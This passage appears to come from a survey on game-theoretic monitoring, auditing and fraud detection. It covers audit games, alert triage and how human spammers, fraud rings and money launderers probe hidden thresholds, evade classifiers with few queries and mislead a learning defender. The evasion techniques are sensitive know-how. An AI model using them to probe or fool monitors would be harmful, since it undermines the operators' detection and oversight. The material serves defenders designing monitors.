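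Adding the punishment makes the problem much harder to solve, because *p* and *x* multiply each other. For any fixed punishment the problem is again a set of linear programs, but the best punishment can be difficult to find. Suppose that each unit of punishment in the two-queue example adds 0.3 to the operator's loss. With no punishment, the best coverages leave a loss of 28.6. With a punishment of 60, the loss is 42.6, of which 24.6 comes from attacks and 18 from the punishment itself. With a punishment just above 63.2, the attacks stop and the loss falls to 19. An operator who tested small increases from zero would see the loss rise and wrongly conclude that no punishment was best.

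Blocki and colleagues got around this by using the fact that, at the best solution, every target the attacker doesn't choose either is exactly as attractive to him as the one he chooses or needs no auditing. Their algorithm sorts the targets and tries each possible cutoff between these two groups, which reduces the problem to one unknown at a time. They proved that it gets as close to the optimum as desired in time that grows polynomially with the number of targets. The proof does not show that hospitals or their employees behave as the model assumes.

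*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), a follow-up by the same group, models several auditors, who can each inspect only some of the targets, and lets the punishment vary by target. This better matches most organisations, where a specialist in payment fraud may be unable to judge an alert about network traffic.

### Choosing among thousands of alerts

In security and audit games, the defender usually either covers a target or doesn't. In an alert queue, an attack may leave one trace or many, and the analyst may read only some of them. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models an auditor with a limited budget who chooses how to prioritise types of alert, while several potential attackers each choose a violation or decide that none is worthwhile. An earlier method by Laszka and colleagues (2017) also ranks types of alert, but inspects every alert of each type it selects.

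Tong and colleagues extend the problem to multiple periods. In each period, the attacker chooses a set of attacks that fits his budget, and these add alerts to the many false ones. The defender sees only the number of alerts of each type and decides how many of each to investigate, picking at random within a type. If it investigates even one alert that an attack raised, the attack fails. The attacker knows the defender's policy and everything that has happened so far, but not which alerts the defender will pick next.

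If a type of alert has *N* alerts, *S* of them from an attack, and the defender investigates *m* at random, the attack escapes with a probability of roughly (1 − *m*/*N*)^*S*. This probability falls quickly as *S* grows. In the intrusion data, a password-guessing attack raised 1,230 alerts of a type with about 7,200 false alerts per period, so ten random checks would catch it 79% of the time. A web attack raised only six alerts, among about 1,600 false ones, so 100 checks would catch it just 32% of the time.

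The data came from Suricata, a widely used program that detects intrusions by matching network traffic against known patterns. Suricata assigns each type of alert a fixed priority, and following such a ranking can fail badly. In the experiment, the top-priority types produced about 48,000 false alerts per half-hour, and the defender could investigate 1,000, so an analyst who followed the ranking would never reach the second level. Four of the seven attacks raised no top-priority alerts, so an attacker could use them without being caught. Two of these four, the web attack and an exploit of the Heartbleed encryption flaw, together took 82 minutes of the attacker's 120-minute budget.

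There are too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues used double oracle. This method starts with a few policies for each side and computes the equilibrium of that small game. It then finds each side's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, adds these responses to the lists and solves the game again. In the two-queue example, if it started with "always check A" and "always attack A", it would soon add "attack B" and then "check B", and arrive at the coverages of 0.615 and 0.385. For the full problem, Tong and colleagues trained neural networks by trial and error to find the best responses. The process stopped within 15 rounds in their experiments, although it isn't guaranteed to.

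On the intrusion data, the resulting policy was about 50% better than spreading the checks evenly over all types of alert, measured by the defender's loss. Spreading them evenly was much better than following Suricata's priorities. Misjudging the attacker's budget increased the defender's loss by only about 5%. In a second experiment, on 284,807 credit card transactions, the policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. The two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than spreading the checks evenly, apparently because they plan for one period at a time while the attacker adapts from one period to the next.

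The advantage did not hold against every attacker. When a simulated fraudster greedily chose the most damaging attacks within his budget, without considering the defender's policy, the method from *Get Your Workload in Order* did 8% to 13% better. Preparing for a strategic attacker can therefore give worse results if the real one is careless. But a fraudster who planned carefully could raise the losses under the *Get Your Workload in Order* method by nearly 18%.

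These results probably understate the damage the best attacker could do, because the "optimal" attacker in the tests was only the best one that the training method found. The game also has no punishment. An attacker who fails can use his full budget again in the next period, so the defender can limit the damage but can't deter him.

### When many people cheat at once

A single attacker has to outguess the auditor, but a large number of attackers can also overwhelm it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model in which many people make claims, such as applications for benefits or credit. Each person is entitled to a certain payment but can claim a different one. The auditor announces the probability of checking each kind of claim, and a check always detects a false claim. The auditor assumes that the resulting equilibrium will be the worst possible one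 for itself.

In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. Falsely claiming 2 brings a penalty of 4 if the auditor checks the claim, so lying is worth 2 − 4*p* when the auditor checks with probability *p*. Applicants entitled to 1 get 1 by being honest, so they are indifferent between lying and honesty at *p* = 0.25. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is close to 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 0.25, the lower group might all lie, which would leave the auditor with 0.25. The auditor therefore has to check at a rate slightly above the threshold.

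With more than two kinds of claim, the solution resembles the two-queue example. The auditor picks a value *u* for lying and checks the higher claims just enough that no false one is worth more than *u*:

probability of a check = (payment − *u*) / penalty.

People entitled to less than *u* lie, and everyone else is honest. Das and colleagues showed that the number of such policies the auditor needs to compare grows only with the square of the number of possible claims. The best policy may tolerate some lying. For instance, if nearly everyone is entitled to the highest payment, paying it to all applicants can be cheaper than checking them.

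They also asked whether the auditor gains by waiting to see how many claims of each kind arrive before it sets the probabilities. It gains nothing if it can buy as many checks as it likes at a fixed price, penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments, and no single applicant can noticeably change the totals. Each applicant cares only about the probability he faces, and a policy fixed in advance can set that.

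With a fixed budget, by contrast, each extra claim lowers the chance that any one claim is checked. Suppose the example has 1,000 applicants and the auditor can check 200 claims. If everybody is honest, 500 people claim 2 and each faces a 40% chance of a check, so lying is worth only 0.4. If everybody claims 2, the chance falls to 20% and lying is worth 1.2. Honesty and universal cheating can therefore each persist under the same budget and penalty. Das and colleagues proved that no policy can rule out universal cheating unless the budget exceeds a threshold, which is 250 checks in this case, whereas an auditor who considered only honest behaviour would have thought 126 were enough.

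Staffing levels set during a quiet period may therefore be too low. A fraud team that copes well with a few attackers may stop deterring them when a new trick spreads and many people try it in the same week. The paper's evidence consists of proofs and simulations with invented payoffs, so it does not show how often real systems switch from one state to the other.

### Can attackers see the odds?

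Most of these models assume that attackers know the checking probabilities. Blocki and colleagues argue that attackers may learn them by watching or the auditor may publish them, and that a good audit system shouldn't rely on secrecy. Tong and colleagues add that in a zero-sum game, a less informed attacker can only do worse. The assumption is therefore cautious if the aim is to limit damage.

Each day's choice has to stay secret, like the app store's random thresholds. If the attacker in the two-queue example finds out each morning which queue the analyst will check, he attacks the other one and earns 63 on average instead of about 1.5. That is more than the 40 he would get if the analyst always checked A.

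Research on where to place intrusion detectors gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing where the monitor looks. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) considers an attacker who is already inside a network and moves step by step towards a valuable target. The defender returns at random times and can protect only a few points. In a small example, two short routes each succeed 80% of the time, a longer one succeeds 35% of the time, and the defender has one detector. An attacker who sees the detector takes the other short route and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender placed the detector on one of the short routes at random and hid the result, the attacker would succeed only 40% of the time, even if he knew the odds. Kouam and Rass themselves consider only fixed placements, because they think randomised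 ones are often difficult to put into practice.

They tested their method on maps of possible attacks on real systems. One was Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable demonstration network. With five detectors placed by their method, the attacker reached a target 9% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the defender guarded the shortest routes. For a mobile warehouse robot, the figures were 2.5% and 16.7%. The robot's map had so few routes that the best placement was the same whether the attacker saw it, guessed it or knew nothing. In Unguard, which has many routes, the best placement depended on what the attacker knew. All these figures assume that a detector never misses an attacker who passes it.

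In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study two separate problems, one where the attacker sees where the sensors are placed and one where the attacker sees only the placement probabilities. They prove that finding the best placement is computationally hard when the attacker can see it, even if the sensors are perfect and all of one type. Their approximate method came within 3.6% of the optimum on average in cases small enough to compute the optimum.

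The assumption is less safe when the aim is deterrence, because a checking rate that attackers underestimate may not deter them. Suppose the true coverage of queue A is 0.625 and an attacker has seen the outcome of 20 attacks on it. His estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. If it is 11 points too low, he expects to earn 17 from an attack that would earn him nothing. To deter attackers who underestimate both coverages by ten points, the operator would need coverages of 0.725 and 0.5, or 1.225 units of checking instead of 1.025. The 2.5% increase that stops all attacks in the model is enough only if attackers know the coverages almost exactly. Publishing the rates could help if attackers believe them.

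### Can the operator collect the penalty?

Das and colleagues assume that the penalty for a false claim is at least as large as the payment and that the auditor can collect it. They mention Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. The state can collect because it can usually trace the car's owner. Hospitals can also identify their employees, and benefits agencies their applicants. An online service may know an attacker only by an account opened the day before, which could make a penalty hard to collect.

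If the penalty of 60 in the two-queue example is the loss of an account, and the attacker can open another for 10, his real penalty is 10. Deterring him then takes coverages of 0.91 and 0.8, or 1.71 units of checking. With one unit, the operator can at best hold his payoff to about 24, compared with 1.5 when the penalty is 60. If new accounts are free, only checking everything would deter him.

Das and colleagues' result that higher penalties allow fewer checks is therefore risky to apply to anonymous users. An operator that raises its official penalty and cuts its checks accordingly will save money on identifiable people. But people who can abandon their accounts avoid the higher penalty, so cutting the checks raises their payoff from attacking.

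The operator can instead collect the penalty in advance. With one unit of checking, a refundable deposit of a little over 53, on top of the 10 that a new account costs, would deter both attacks. Holding back a new seller's first payouts has a similar effect. But honest newcomers would have to put up the same money, and some would go elsewhere.

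## What an attacker learns from being caught, and what it costs

An attacker who loses a deposit or an account learns from the loss that the monitor flagged something he did. He also learns from attempts that go through. Gathering this feedback uses up attempts, time and accounts, so how much he gathers depends on what the monitor's reactions reveal and what he must give up to provoke them.

### What each reaction reveals

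*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software Facebook used against spam, fake accounts and phishing. It could block an action, ask the user to prove their identity, or disable the account. It could also respond in ways the attacker did not see.

An attacker learns the most from an immediate block. Suppose a spammer sends 16 versions of an advertisement from one account and the fifth bounces within a second. He knows which version to drop, unless the filter was counting messages and would have blocked the fifth whatever it said. He can check by sending the fifth version from another account.

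If the provider instead closes the account the next day, any of the 16 versions could be responsible. If only one was, the spammer can find it by sending half of them from a new account, waiting a day to see whether the account survives, and repeating the test on whichever half must contain it. This takes four more days and, on average, two more accounts.

An attacker who is given a challenge, such as a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for software, learns that the monitor has classed his activity as suspicious but not certainly malicious. He also gets a chance to continue. Stein and colleagues report that the Koobface malware passed such puzzles on to the owners of infected computers, warning that the machines would shut down unless the owners solved them. Many did, and Koobface solved about as many puzzles as people normally do.

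Silence is the hardest response to interpret. Suppose the spammer believes that the filter flags half his messages, and that the provider returns half of the flagged ones and discards the rest. Of every four messages, one is returned, one is discarded and two arrive, so a message that gets no reaction has a one-in-three chance of having been discarded. Silence would mean the message had arrived if the provider returned every flagged message, but he would learn nothing from it if the provider returned none.

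He can also learn from his sales, but slowly. If one delivered message in 10,000 leads to a sale, he has a 37% chance of selling nothing with 10,000 messages even when all of them arrive. With 30,000 messages, that chance falls to 5%, so if he still has no sales, he can be fairly sure that something is wrong. At 10 cents per thousand, those 30,000 messages cost him $3.

### Bracketing a hidden threshold

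An attacker learns more from a monitor's reactions when he can compare them. Suppose a bank freezes any account that makes a transfer above a secret limit. A money launderer has lost accounts after transfers of $9,000, $7,400 and $6,200, while transfers of $3,000, $4,800 and $5,500 went through. The limit must lie between $5,500 and $6,200, and he can narrow it further only by trying an amount in that range.

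Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, build the upper half of this bracket into a model of banks that pool their information about suspicious transfers. A detection model gives each transfer a risk score between 0 and 1, and a regulator freezes those that score at or above a threshold *τ*. The launderer's estimate of the threshold is

implied threshold = lowest risk score among the accounts frozen so far.

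If *τ* stays the same, this estimate is never too low and usually too high. When the scores of *n* frozen accounts are spread evenly between *τ* and 1, the lowest is on average (1 − *τ*)/(*n* + 1) above the threshold. With *τ* at 0.5, the average estimate is 0.6 after four freezes and 0.51 after 49. A launderer who keeps his scores just below his estimate after four freezes may well lose another account, though that freeze would improve the estimate. He would be safer aiming for the scores of transfers that went through.

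The rule also assumes that the launderer can see the scores. A real launderer sees amounts, dates and recipients, and has to guess how the bank's software combines them. Because the rule uses the lowest score in the whole history, the estimate can never rise, so he would stay cautious long after a regulator had relaxed the threshold.

Ni and colleagues' launderer then chooses his next set of transfers to maximise

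expected value of the laundered money − (probability of detection × penalty) − cost of adapting.

A launderer can adapt by splitting large transfers, changing their timing, using other intermediaries or replacing his accounts. Ni and colleagues' simulation, which uses 1.4 million synthetic transactions, allows him only to split transfers or make fewer of them. On an arbitrary scale, it assigns a penalty of 1 to cutting large transfers in half and 0.25 to making half as many. With a fixed threshold, adaptation reduced a standard measure of how well the scores separate illicit from legitimate transfers by 13.7%. Under the scheme Ni and colleagues propose, which rewards banks for early and accurate warnings, the reduction was between 1.2% and 3.9%, depending on how strongly the scheme favoured early warnings. They present these figures as an illustration of the theory, and a launderer with more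 ways to adapt might have done better.

This launderer learns from past freezes but never makes a transfer just to learn from it. An attacker who did would have to decide how many accounts to risk for that knowledge.

### The price of a search

A textbook problem about breaking jars shows how to work out what an attacker loses by being caught. Northeastern University's *Homework Module 6* (2014) asks students to find the highest rung of a ladder from which a glass jar can fall without breaking. With only one jar, they must start at the bottom and go up one rung at a time, which may take as many drops as there are rungs. With enough jars, they can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each drop. Another Northeastern assignment credits the problem to an algorithms textbook by Kleinberg and Tardos.

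For an attacker, the rungs are levels of activity, such as messages per hour, and a broken jar is a lost account. Suppose there are 1,024 levels, and the lowest one that the monitor flags is equally likely to be any of them. An attempt costs 0.01, and a flag also costs the attacker an account worth 20. The average results of three ways of searching are:

| Method | Attempts | Flagged attempts | Total cost |
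|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 10 | 5 | about 100 |
| Go up 32 levels at a time until flagged, then return to the last safe level and go up singly | 33 | 2 | about 40 |
| Go up one level at a time | about 500 | 1 | about 25 |

Halving the range takes one-fiftieth as many attempts as going up one level at a time, but it costs the attacker four times as much. A defender who counted only attempts would therefore misjudge the attacker's cost and prepare for the wrong kind of search.

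The cheapest search method depends on how much an account costs relative to an attempt. Binary search is the cheapest of the three when that ratio is below about 8 to 1, 32-level steps are cheapest between about 8 to 1 and 500 to 1, and climbing one level at a time is cheapest above that. The ratio here is 2,000 to 1, which favours climbing one level at a time. An operator that makes accounts more expensive should therefore expect attackers to shift towards slower climbs. Binary search jumps around and triggers many flags, whereas a slow climb looks like a growing business until it triggers its only flag.

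The slow climb also takes time. At one attempt an hour, 500 attempts take three weeks, and the operator may move the threshold before the attacker has found it. But an attacker can profit during the climb. For example, a spammer who sends slightly more each day earns money from the messages that get through.

An attacker may also stop before the monitor flags him. Suppose his account is worth 20 to him and each attempt takes 0.01 of effort. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 1,000 levels, one more step has a 0.1% chance of losing the account, so his expected loss, including effort, is 0.03. When only 100 possible levels remain, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is 0.21. If one more level of activity is worth 0.10 to him, he will have stopped by then. The operator would see no flag, even though the attacker had been testing the monitor for weeks.

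Random thresholds, like those in the app store example, make learning more expensive. If the monitor flags a certain level a quarter of the time, the attacker learns little from a single flag. He needs about 75 attempts to estimate that probability with a typical error of five percentage points. The monitor would flag about 19 of them, and the lost accounts would cost him about 375.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) makes the same objection to research on adversarial examples, which had measured attacks by their total number of queries even though flagged queries harm the attacker more. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review, adds that a flagged query can lead to rate limits, block lists and human intervention, and that a few hundred are more than enough to alert a defender. Later flags in a search may therefore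 do the attacker more damage than earlier ones. By the hundredth flag, an analyst may be looking for what the lost accounts have in common, and could close the remaining ones too.

*An Adversarial Strategic Game for Machine Learning as a Service* (Sun, Alpcan and colleagues, 2023) measures the attacker's losses in banned accounts. The attacker starts with a stock of accounts on an online service and decides how aggressively to use each one. An imperfect detector reports on the accounts, and the defender chooses which to ban. On a small test system, attackers using five patterns of attack lost a total of 6,152 accounts against the paper's defence, compared with 1,020 against an earlier defence that monitors queries.

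Against the earlier defence, the attacker lost 754 accounts with the most aggressive pattern but only eight with one of the stealthy ones, a difference the totals don't show. An attacker who had to pay for accounts would therefore choose the stealthy pattern. Against Sun and colleagues' defence, the attacker lost at least 954 accounts with every pattern. But all the tests ran for a fixed period, so a slow attack may also have achieved less in that time.

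### Searching through many features

A ladder has one dimension, but a spam filter may use thousands of features. Lowd and Meek asked how the number of queries an attacker needs grows with the number of features. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes. He can submit any message and see whether the filter flags it, and he knows how much each change reduces the message's value to him. He wants the most valuable message that gets through, so he doesn't have to learn everything about the filter.

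They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose first that features can vary continuously. The attacker starts with a flagged message and one that passes, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the label changes. The last feature he changed must affect the total. He adjusts it, repeatedly halving the range of possible values, until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold. He then varies each of the other features and works out its weight from how far he has to move it to change the label.

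Once the attacker knows the monitor's weights, he only needs to change the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Suppose a unit of account age lowers the score by 3 and costs 2, while a unit of rewording lowers it by 1 and costs 0.5. If a message scores 6 points too high, disguising it costs 4 with account age and 3 with rewording.

Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get as close as desired to the lowest possible cost with a polynomial number of queries. That number can still be very large, but it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which depends on the number of features and on how many digits it takes to write down the classifier and the two starting messages. An exhaustive search of yes-or-no features, by contrast, can double in length with each added feature.

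The search is harder when the filter records only whether each word is present or absent. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the label is NP-hard. The attacker doesn't need to know which words matter if all changes count equally. He starts from the message that passes and moves it back towards his advertisement, undoing any change he doesn't need to get past the filter and replacing two changes with one where he can. He ends up with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries is again polynomial.

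They tested this method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the simulated attacker chose from 1,000 common words, the median search took 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against the other. With 23,000 words from a dictionary, the medians rose to 119,000 and 261,000, and the longest search took almost 6.5 million. More than half the searches ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. These figures exclude the runs, 16% against one filter and 28% against the other, in which the attacker could not begin because it never found a word that mattered.

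Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they thought an attacker who understood spam could use far fewer queries. They also counted all queries equally. That suits the situation they had in mind, where a spammer sends messages to his own test account and sees which ones the filter blocks. At 0.01 per message, 10,000 queries would cost him 100. If one query in ten also lost him an account worth 20, the same search would cost 20,100.

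*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to classifiers with certain curved boundaries. Either the flagged or the unflagged inputs must form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A polynomial number of queries is again enough, and the attacker does not need to work out the shape of the boundary.

Lowd and Meek left open whether similar results hold when a filter makes random errors, or when queries are so expensive that the attacker can only watch. They also asked whether what an attacker learns would still help against a filter that the operator frequently retrains.

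### The attack cycle at Facebook

On a real platform, the attacker's search and the operator's retraining happen together. The clearest early account of this comes from Stein and colleagues, who divide the contest into four phases:

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack is running and Facebook has not detected it | Attacker |
| Detection | Facebook has detected the attack and is preparing a response | Attacker |
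| Defence | The response has made the attack ineffective | Facebook |
| Mutation | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around the response | Facebook |

The attacker controls the detection phase because his messages still get through while Facebook trains a model or updates its rules. During the mutation phase he achieves little until he finds a new method, so Facebook has control. Facebook therefore tries to make attacks unprofitable by shortening the attack and detection phases and lengthening the defence and mutation phases.

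In an invented example, an attacker earns 50 an hour during the attack phase, which lasts eight hours, and the detection phase, which lasts two. He earns nothing and spends 10 an hour during the defence phase, which lasts six hours, and the mutation phase, which lasts 30. He makes 500 − 360 = 140 per cycle. If Facebook detects the attack after five hours instead of eight, he earns only 350 and loses 10 per cycle. He also loses 10 per cycle if Facebook detects the attack no faster but relies on features that take him 45 hours to change instead of 30.

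Speed matters even more when an attack spreads from user to user. Stein and colleagues graphed a phishing attack that began with a small set of accounts. Its messages linked to a page that collected passwords, and the attacker used each captured account to send more messages. Facebook detected the attack in hour eight, responded immediately and began returning the accounts to their owners, and the volume of messages then fell. If the number of messages in such an attack doubled every hour, stopping it after five hours instead of eight would prevent 88% of them.

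This is why Stein and colleagues sometimes prefer a quick response to an accurate one. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000.

The defence phase lasts until the attacker realises that his messages have stopped working. Attackers used test accounts to check for this, and Facebook tried to mislead them, for instance by letting a suspected phishing account see its own messages when nobody else could.

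The length of the mutation phase depends on what the attacker has to change. In an earlier phishing campaign, Facebook filtered messages by their predictable subject lines and wording. The attackers disguised the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, so Facebook turned to users' spam reports, signs of the disguise and the senders' IP addresses. To get around the address checks, the attackers had to send through networks of hijacked computers and proxies, which was much harder than altering text. Stein and colleagues concluded that a monitor should prefer features that are hard for attackers to change, even though machine learning usually selects features only by how much they improve accuracy. *Protecting the Graph*, a talk Stein gave the same year (Stein, 2011), described domains and URLs as cheap and text as cheaper.

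Attackers also valued fake accounts less than accounts stolen from real users, because fake accounts had no history and few trusted connections. They therefore took less care of the fake ones. In the ladder example, this would favour testing with fake accounts and saving the stolen ones for levels that had proved safe. Detecting fake accounts early reduces their value further, but it also means that attackers lose less when a test gets one caught.

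The paper describes its authors' own system and does not measure how much the attackers spent or how many gave up. It is good evidence that attackers adapted to what Facebook did, but weaker evidence that the cycle made attacks unprofitable.

### What later platform studies add

In *Following Their Footsteps*, DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) tested experimentally how much different responses to detection reveal to an attacker. They studied businesses that make customers more popular on Instagram by logging in with the customers' passwords and then following other users or liking their photos on a large scale. The researchers set daily limits on these actions, based mostly on how active ordinary accounts were. For six weeks, Instagram immediately blocked follows above the limit for one tenth of accounts. For another tenth, it allowed those follows but removed them a day later. A third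 group served as a control.

The services reacted to the blocks at once. They cut their follows to just below the limit and then kept testing it. They did not react to the delayed removals, even when the researchers later applied them to 90% of the services' accounts for a week. Blocking and delayed removal left the same number of follows in place, so the services reacted differently because of what they could learn from each. One service took three weeks to adapt to blocked likes, perhaps because it first had to write software to detect them.

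Instagram did not close the accounts affected by these blocks, because their owners also used them for legitimate purposes. A service could therefore learn from a flagged attempt while losing little more than the blocked follow or like, so it made sense to test the limit every day. Instagram went on blocking likes for several more months, and all the services eventually moved this activity to other networks, where the limits did not apply.

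*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) extends the preference for features that are hard for an attacker to change. An attacker can easily change how many friend requests his account sends, but not how many all of its friends send. The paper's system for Facebook therefore classifies an account mainly by the properties and behaviour of the people, groups and devices connected to it, using more than 20,000 features. This should also make the detection threshold harder to infer, because the attacker can no longer raise his score one step at a time and watch for a reaction.

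Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours, but Xu and colleagues had no reports of this after they introduced theirs. During a month of measurements, at least 97% of the accounts the system flagged were abusive, and its share of detections did not fall. They estimate that it reduced abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8% of all accounts. The lack of visible adaptation is encouraging, but a month may be too short to rule out slower changes by attackers who value the accounts.

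They also warn that a new detector may look better in a test on a small group of users than it will after the full launch. After Facebook stops an attack, the attacker keeps trying variations until one works or the attack is no longer worth continuing, but in a small test he may lose too little to bother adapting. The Instagram services, however, did adapt when Instagram blocked only a tenth of accounts. DeKoven and colleagues suspected that the reaction was automated, and they found openly available code for one service that checked for blocks. An attacker whose software checks every account can respond to small losses.

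## How a monitor can learn while controlling what it reveals

An operator can learn about attackers from how they react to the monitor, just as attackers learn about the monitor from how it reacts to them. Suppose the payment company from the earlier examples doesn't know how much a fraud brings in, only that the deterrence threshold lies between 40% and 72%. It announces a detection rate of 56% and keeps it for a month. If fraud continues, the threshold must be higher than 56%, and if fraud stops, it must be lower. Each test halves the range, so after five months the company knows the threshold to within one percentage point.

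This search relies on attackers being myopic, meaning that they do whatever benefits them most this month without considering what the company will learn from it. It also looks for a single number, whereas a classifier may have thousands of weights.

### Two kinds of regret

Researchers judge a learning method by its regret, which is the loss the operator suffered minus the loss of the best fixed classifier it could have used instead. The difficulty is that senders would have submitted something else if the operator had used another classifier. Let *L*ₜ(*h*, *g*) be the loss in round *t* from applying classifier *h* to what the sender submits in response to classifier *g*, and let *h*ₜ be the classifier the operator actually used. Then

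external regret = Σ *L*ₜ(*h*ₜ, *h*ₜ) − min over *h* of Σ *L*ₜ(*h*, *h*ₜ)

Stackelberg regret = Σ *L*ₜ(*h*ₜ, *h*ₜ) − min over *h* of Σ *L*ₜ(*h*, *h*).

External regret compares classifiers on the submissions that actually arrived. Stackelberg regret lets senders respond to each alternative.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, constructed an example with two classifiers in which these measures recommend opposite choices. The error rates are:

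| | Messages written in response to A | Messages written in response to B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 20% | 90% |
| Classifier B | 5% | 25% |

An operator who uses filter A on 10,000 messages makes 2,000 errors. Replaying the same messages through filter B gives only 500. But if the operator switches to B, senders adapt and the errors rise to 2,500. Replaying these new messages through A gives 9,000 errors, although actually switching back would reduce the errors to 2,000. Chen and colleagues prove that in this example any method that does well on one kind of regret does badly on the other. Testing a new filter on old mail can therefore mislead an operator, however much old mail is available.

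### Learning round by round

In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) designed a method that keeps Stackelberg regret low without knowing how much senders give up by changing their messages. In each round, the operator commits to a linear classifier and a new sender arrives. A spammer sees the classifier and changes his message to raise its legitimacy score, as long as the higher score is worth what he gives up. The operator sees the changed message and later learns whether it was spam, but never sees the original or how much the spammer gave up by changing it, which may vary between spammers.

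Legitimate senders do not alter their mail in this model. Dong and colleagues chose this assumption because a classifier could otherwise achieve its accuracy by forcing honest people to rewrite their mail, as in the school example.

After a legitimate message, the operator can calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would have altered its loss, and it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It can't do this after a spam message, because the spammer would have sent a different message if the weights had been different. The operator therefore adds a small random change to the weights before each round and uses the resulting loss to estimate the slope of the loss. Suppose a filter has one weight, currently 2, and the operator tries either 2.1 or 1.9 with equal probability. If the losses would be 0.62 and 0.58, the estimate is 0.62/0.1 = 6.2 in the first case and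 −0.58/0.1 = −5.8 in the second. Each estimate is far off, but they average to 0.2, the slope between the two points, so the operator lowers the weight over many rounds.

This noise slows learning. If spammers make up a fixed share of senders, the bound on total Stackelberg regret grows as the number of rounds raised to the power 3/4. Halving the average regret per round can then take 16 times as many rounds, instead of four times as many if nobody is strategic. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses all the senders in advance.

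The method requires that doubling a change more than doubles its cost to the spammer. For example, if the cost is half the square of the change, a spammer facing a weight of *w* on a feature moves that feature by *w*. Such costs make the operator's loss convex, so following its slope downhill leads to the best classifier. If each unit of change cost the same, a spammer in this model would either change nothing or change the feature without limit, because every extra point of score has the same value to him. Real spammers mostly care about getting past the threshold, and a higher score beyond it may be worth nothing to them.

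Chen and colleagues replace the smooth costs with a limit on how far a sender can move. The operator knows the limit but not the sender's payoffs, and its loss depends only on whether it made an error. Suppose a filter flags scores at or above its threshold, a spammer can shift his score by at most 0.05, and he submits a message that scores 0.40. His original score was between 0.35 and 0.45, so under any other threshold he would have submitted a message scoring between 0.30 and 0.50. A threshold below 0.30 would have caught him, and one above 0.50 would have missed him. From this one message, the operator learns how most thresholds would have performed and remains uncertain only about those between 0.30 and 0.50.

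Their algorithm, Grinder, applies this reasoning to linear classifiers with many features. It divides the possible classifiers into regions, picks one at random, favouring those that have done well, and splits the regions further as messages arrive. Its regret bound depends on the size of the smallest region it creates, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

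Both methods need the true label after every round. A payment company may get it when a customer complains, but an operator that never discovers the attacks it missed would learn mainly from the cases it flagged.

An operator that knows the cost of changes can try to limit manipulation as well as errors. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) assumes a known cost per unit of change and lets every sender manipulate, including honest ones. Under further conditions, its main algorithm makes only a finite number of errors and leads senders to change their features only a finite number of times. An earlier method also limits errors but can leave senders manipulating forever, which means honest senders may have to keep adjusting their mail.

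### Acting like a different attacker

A forward-looking attacker also weighs what the monitor will learn from his behaviour. Suppose one fraud ring controls all the payment company's potential attackers, who now make up 2% of users. The true deterrence threshold is 50%, so when the company tests a detection rate of 56%, each fraud loses the ring $9.60 on average. The ring attacks anyway. The company then tests 64%, where each fraud loses $22.40 on average, and the ring attacks again.

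The company concludes that the threshold is above 64%. Deterring fraud would then cost more than $2.05 per user in false alarms, while tolerating it at a detection rate of 20.4% costs $1.80, so the company gives up on deterrence. The ring has sacrificed $32 per account and now earns $47 a month from each one. Its true profit on each undetected fraud is $80, but the company cannot tell its behaviour from that of a ring that makes more than $142.

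Gan, Guo and colleagues studied this kind of deception in security games in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019). In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B, but nothing if the target is guarded. If the defender knows these values, it guards A three-quarters of the time, so the attacker gains 0.75 on average and the defender loses 0.25. If the attacker instead behaves as though both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to guard them equally. The attacker can then attack A and gain 1.50 on average, while the defender loses 0.50.

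They prove that in security games it is always optimal for the attacker to lead the defender to its maximin strategy, the one that does best against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed that strategy without observing anyone, so it gains nothing from learning. The proof leaves out what the attacker gives up during the learning phase, like the ring's $32, and assumes that he continues the deception afterwards.

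It also assumes a single attacker. A thousand independent fraudsters would find the deception much harder, because each would bear the full cost of his own unprofitable attacks while sharing the benefit with everyone else. An operator should therefore worry more about deception when a few groups carry out most of the attacks.

One remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the two-target example, it could guard B slightly less than half the time whenever equal coverage appears to be best. An attacker pretending that the targets are equally valuable must then attack B, where he earns about 0.5, so he would do better to behave honestly and earn 0.75.

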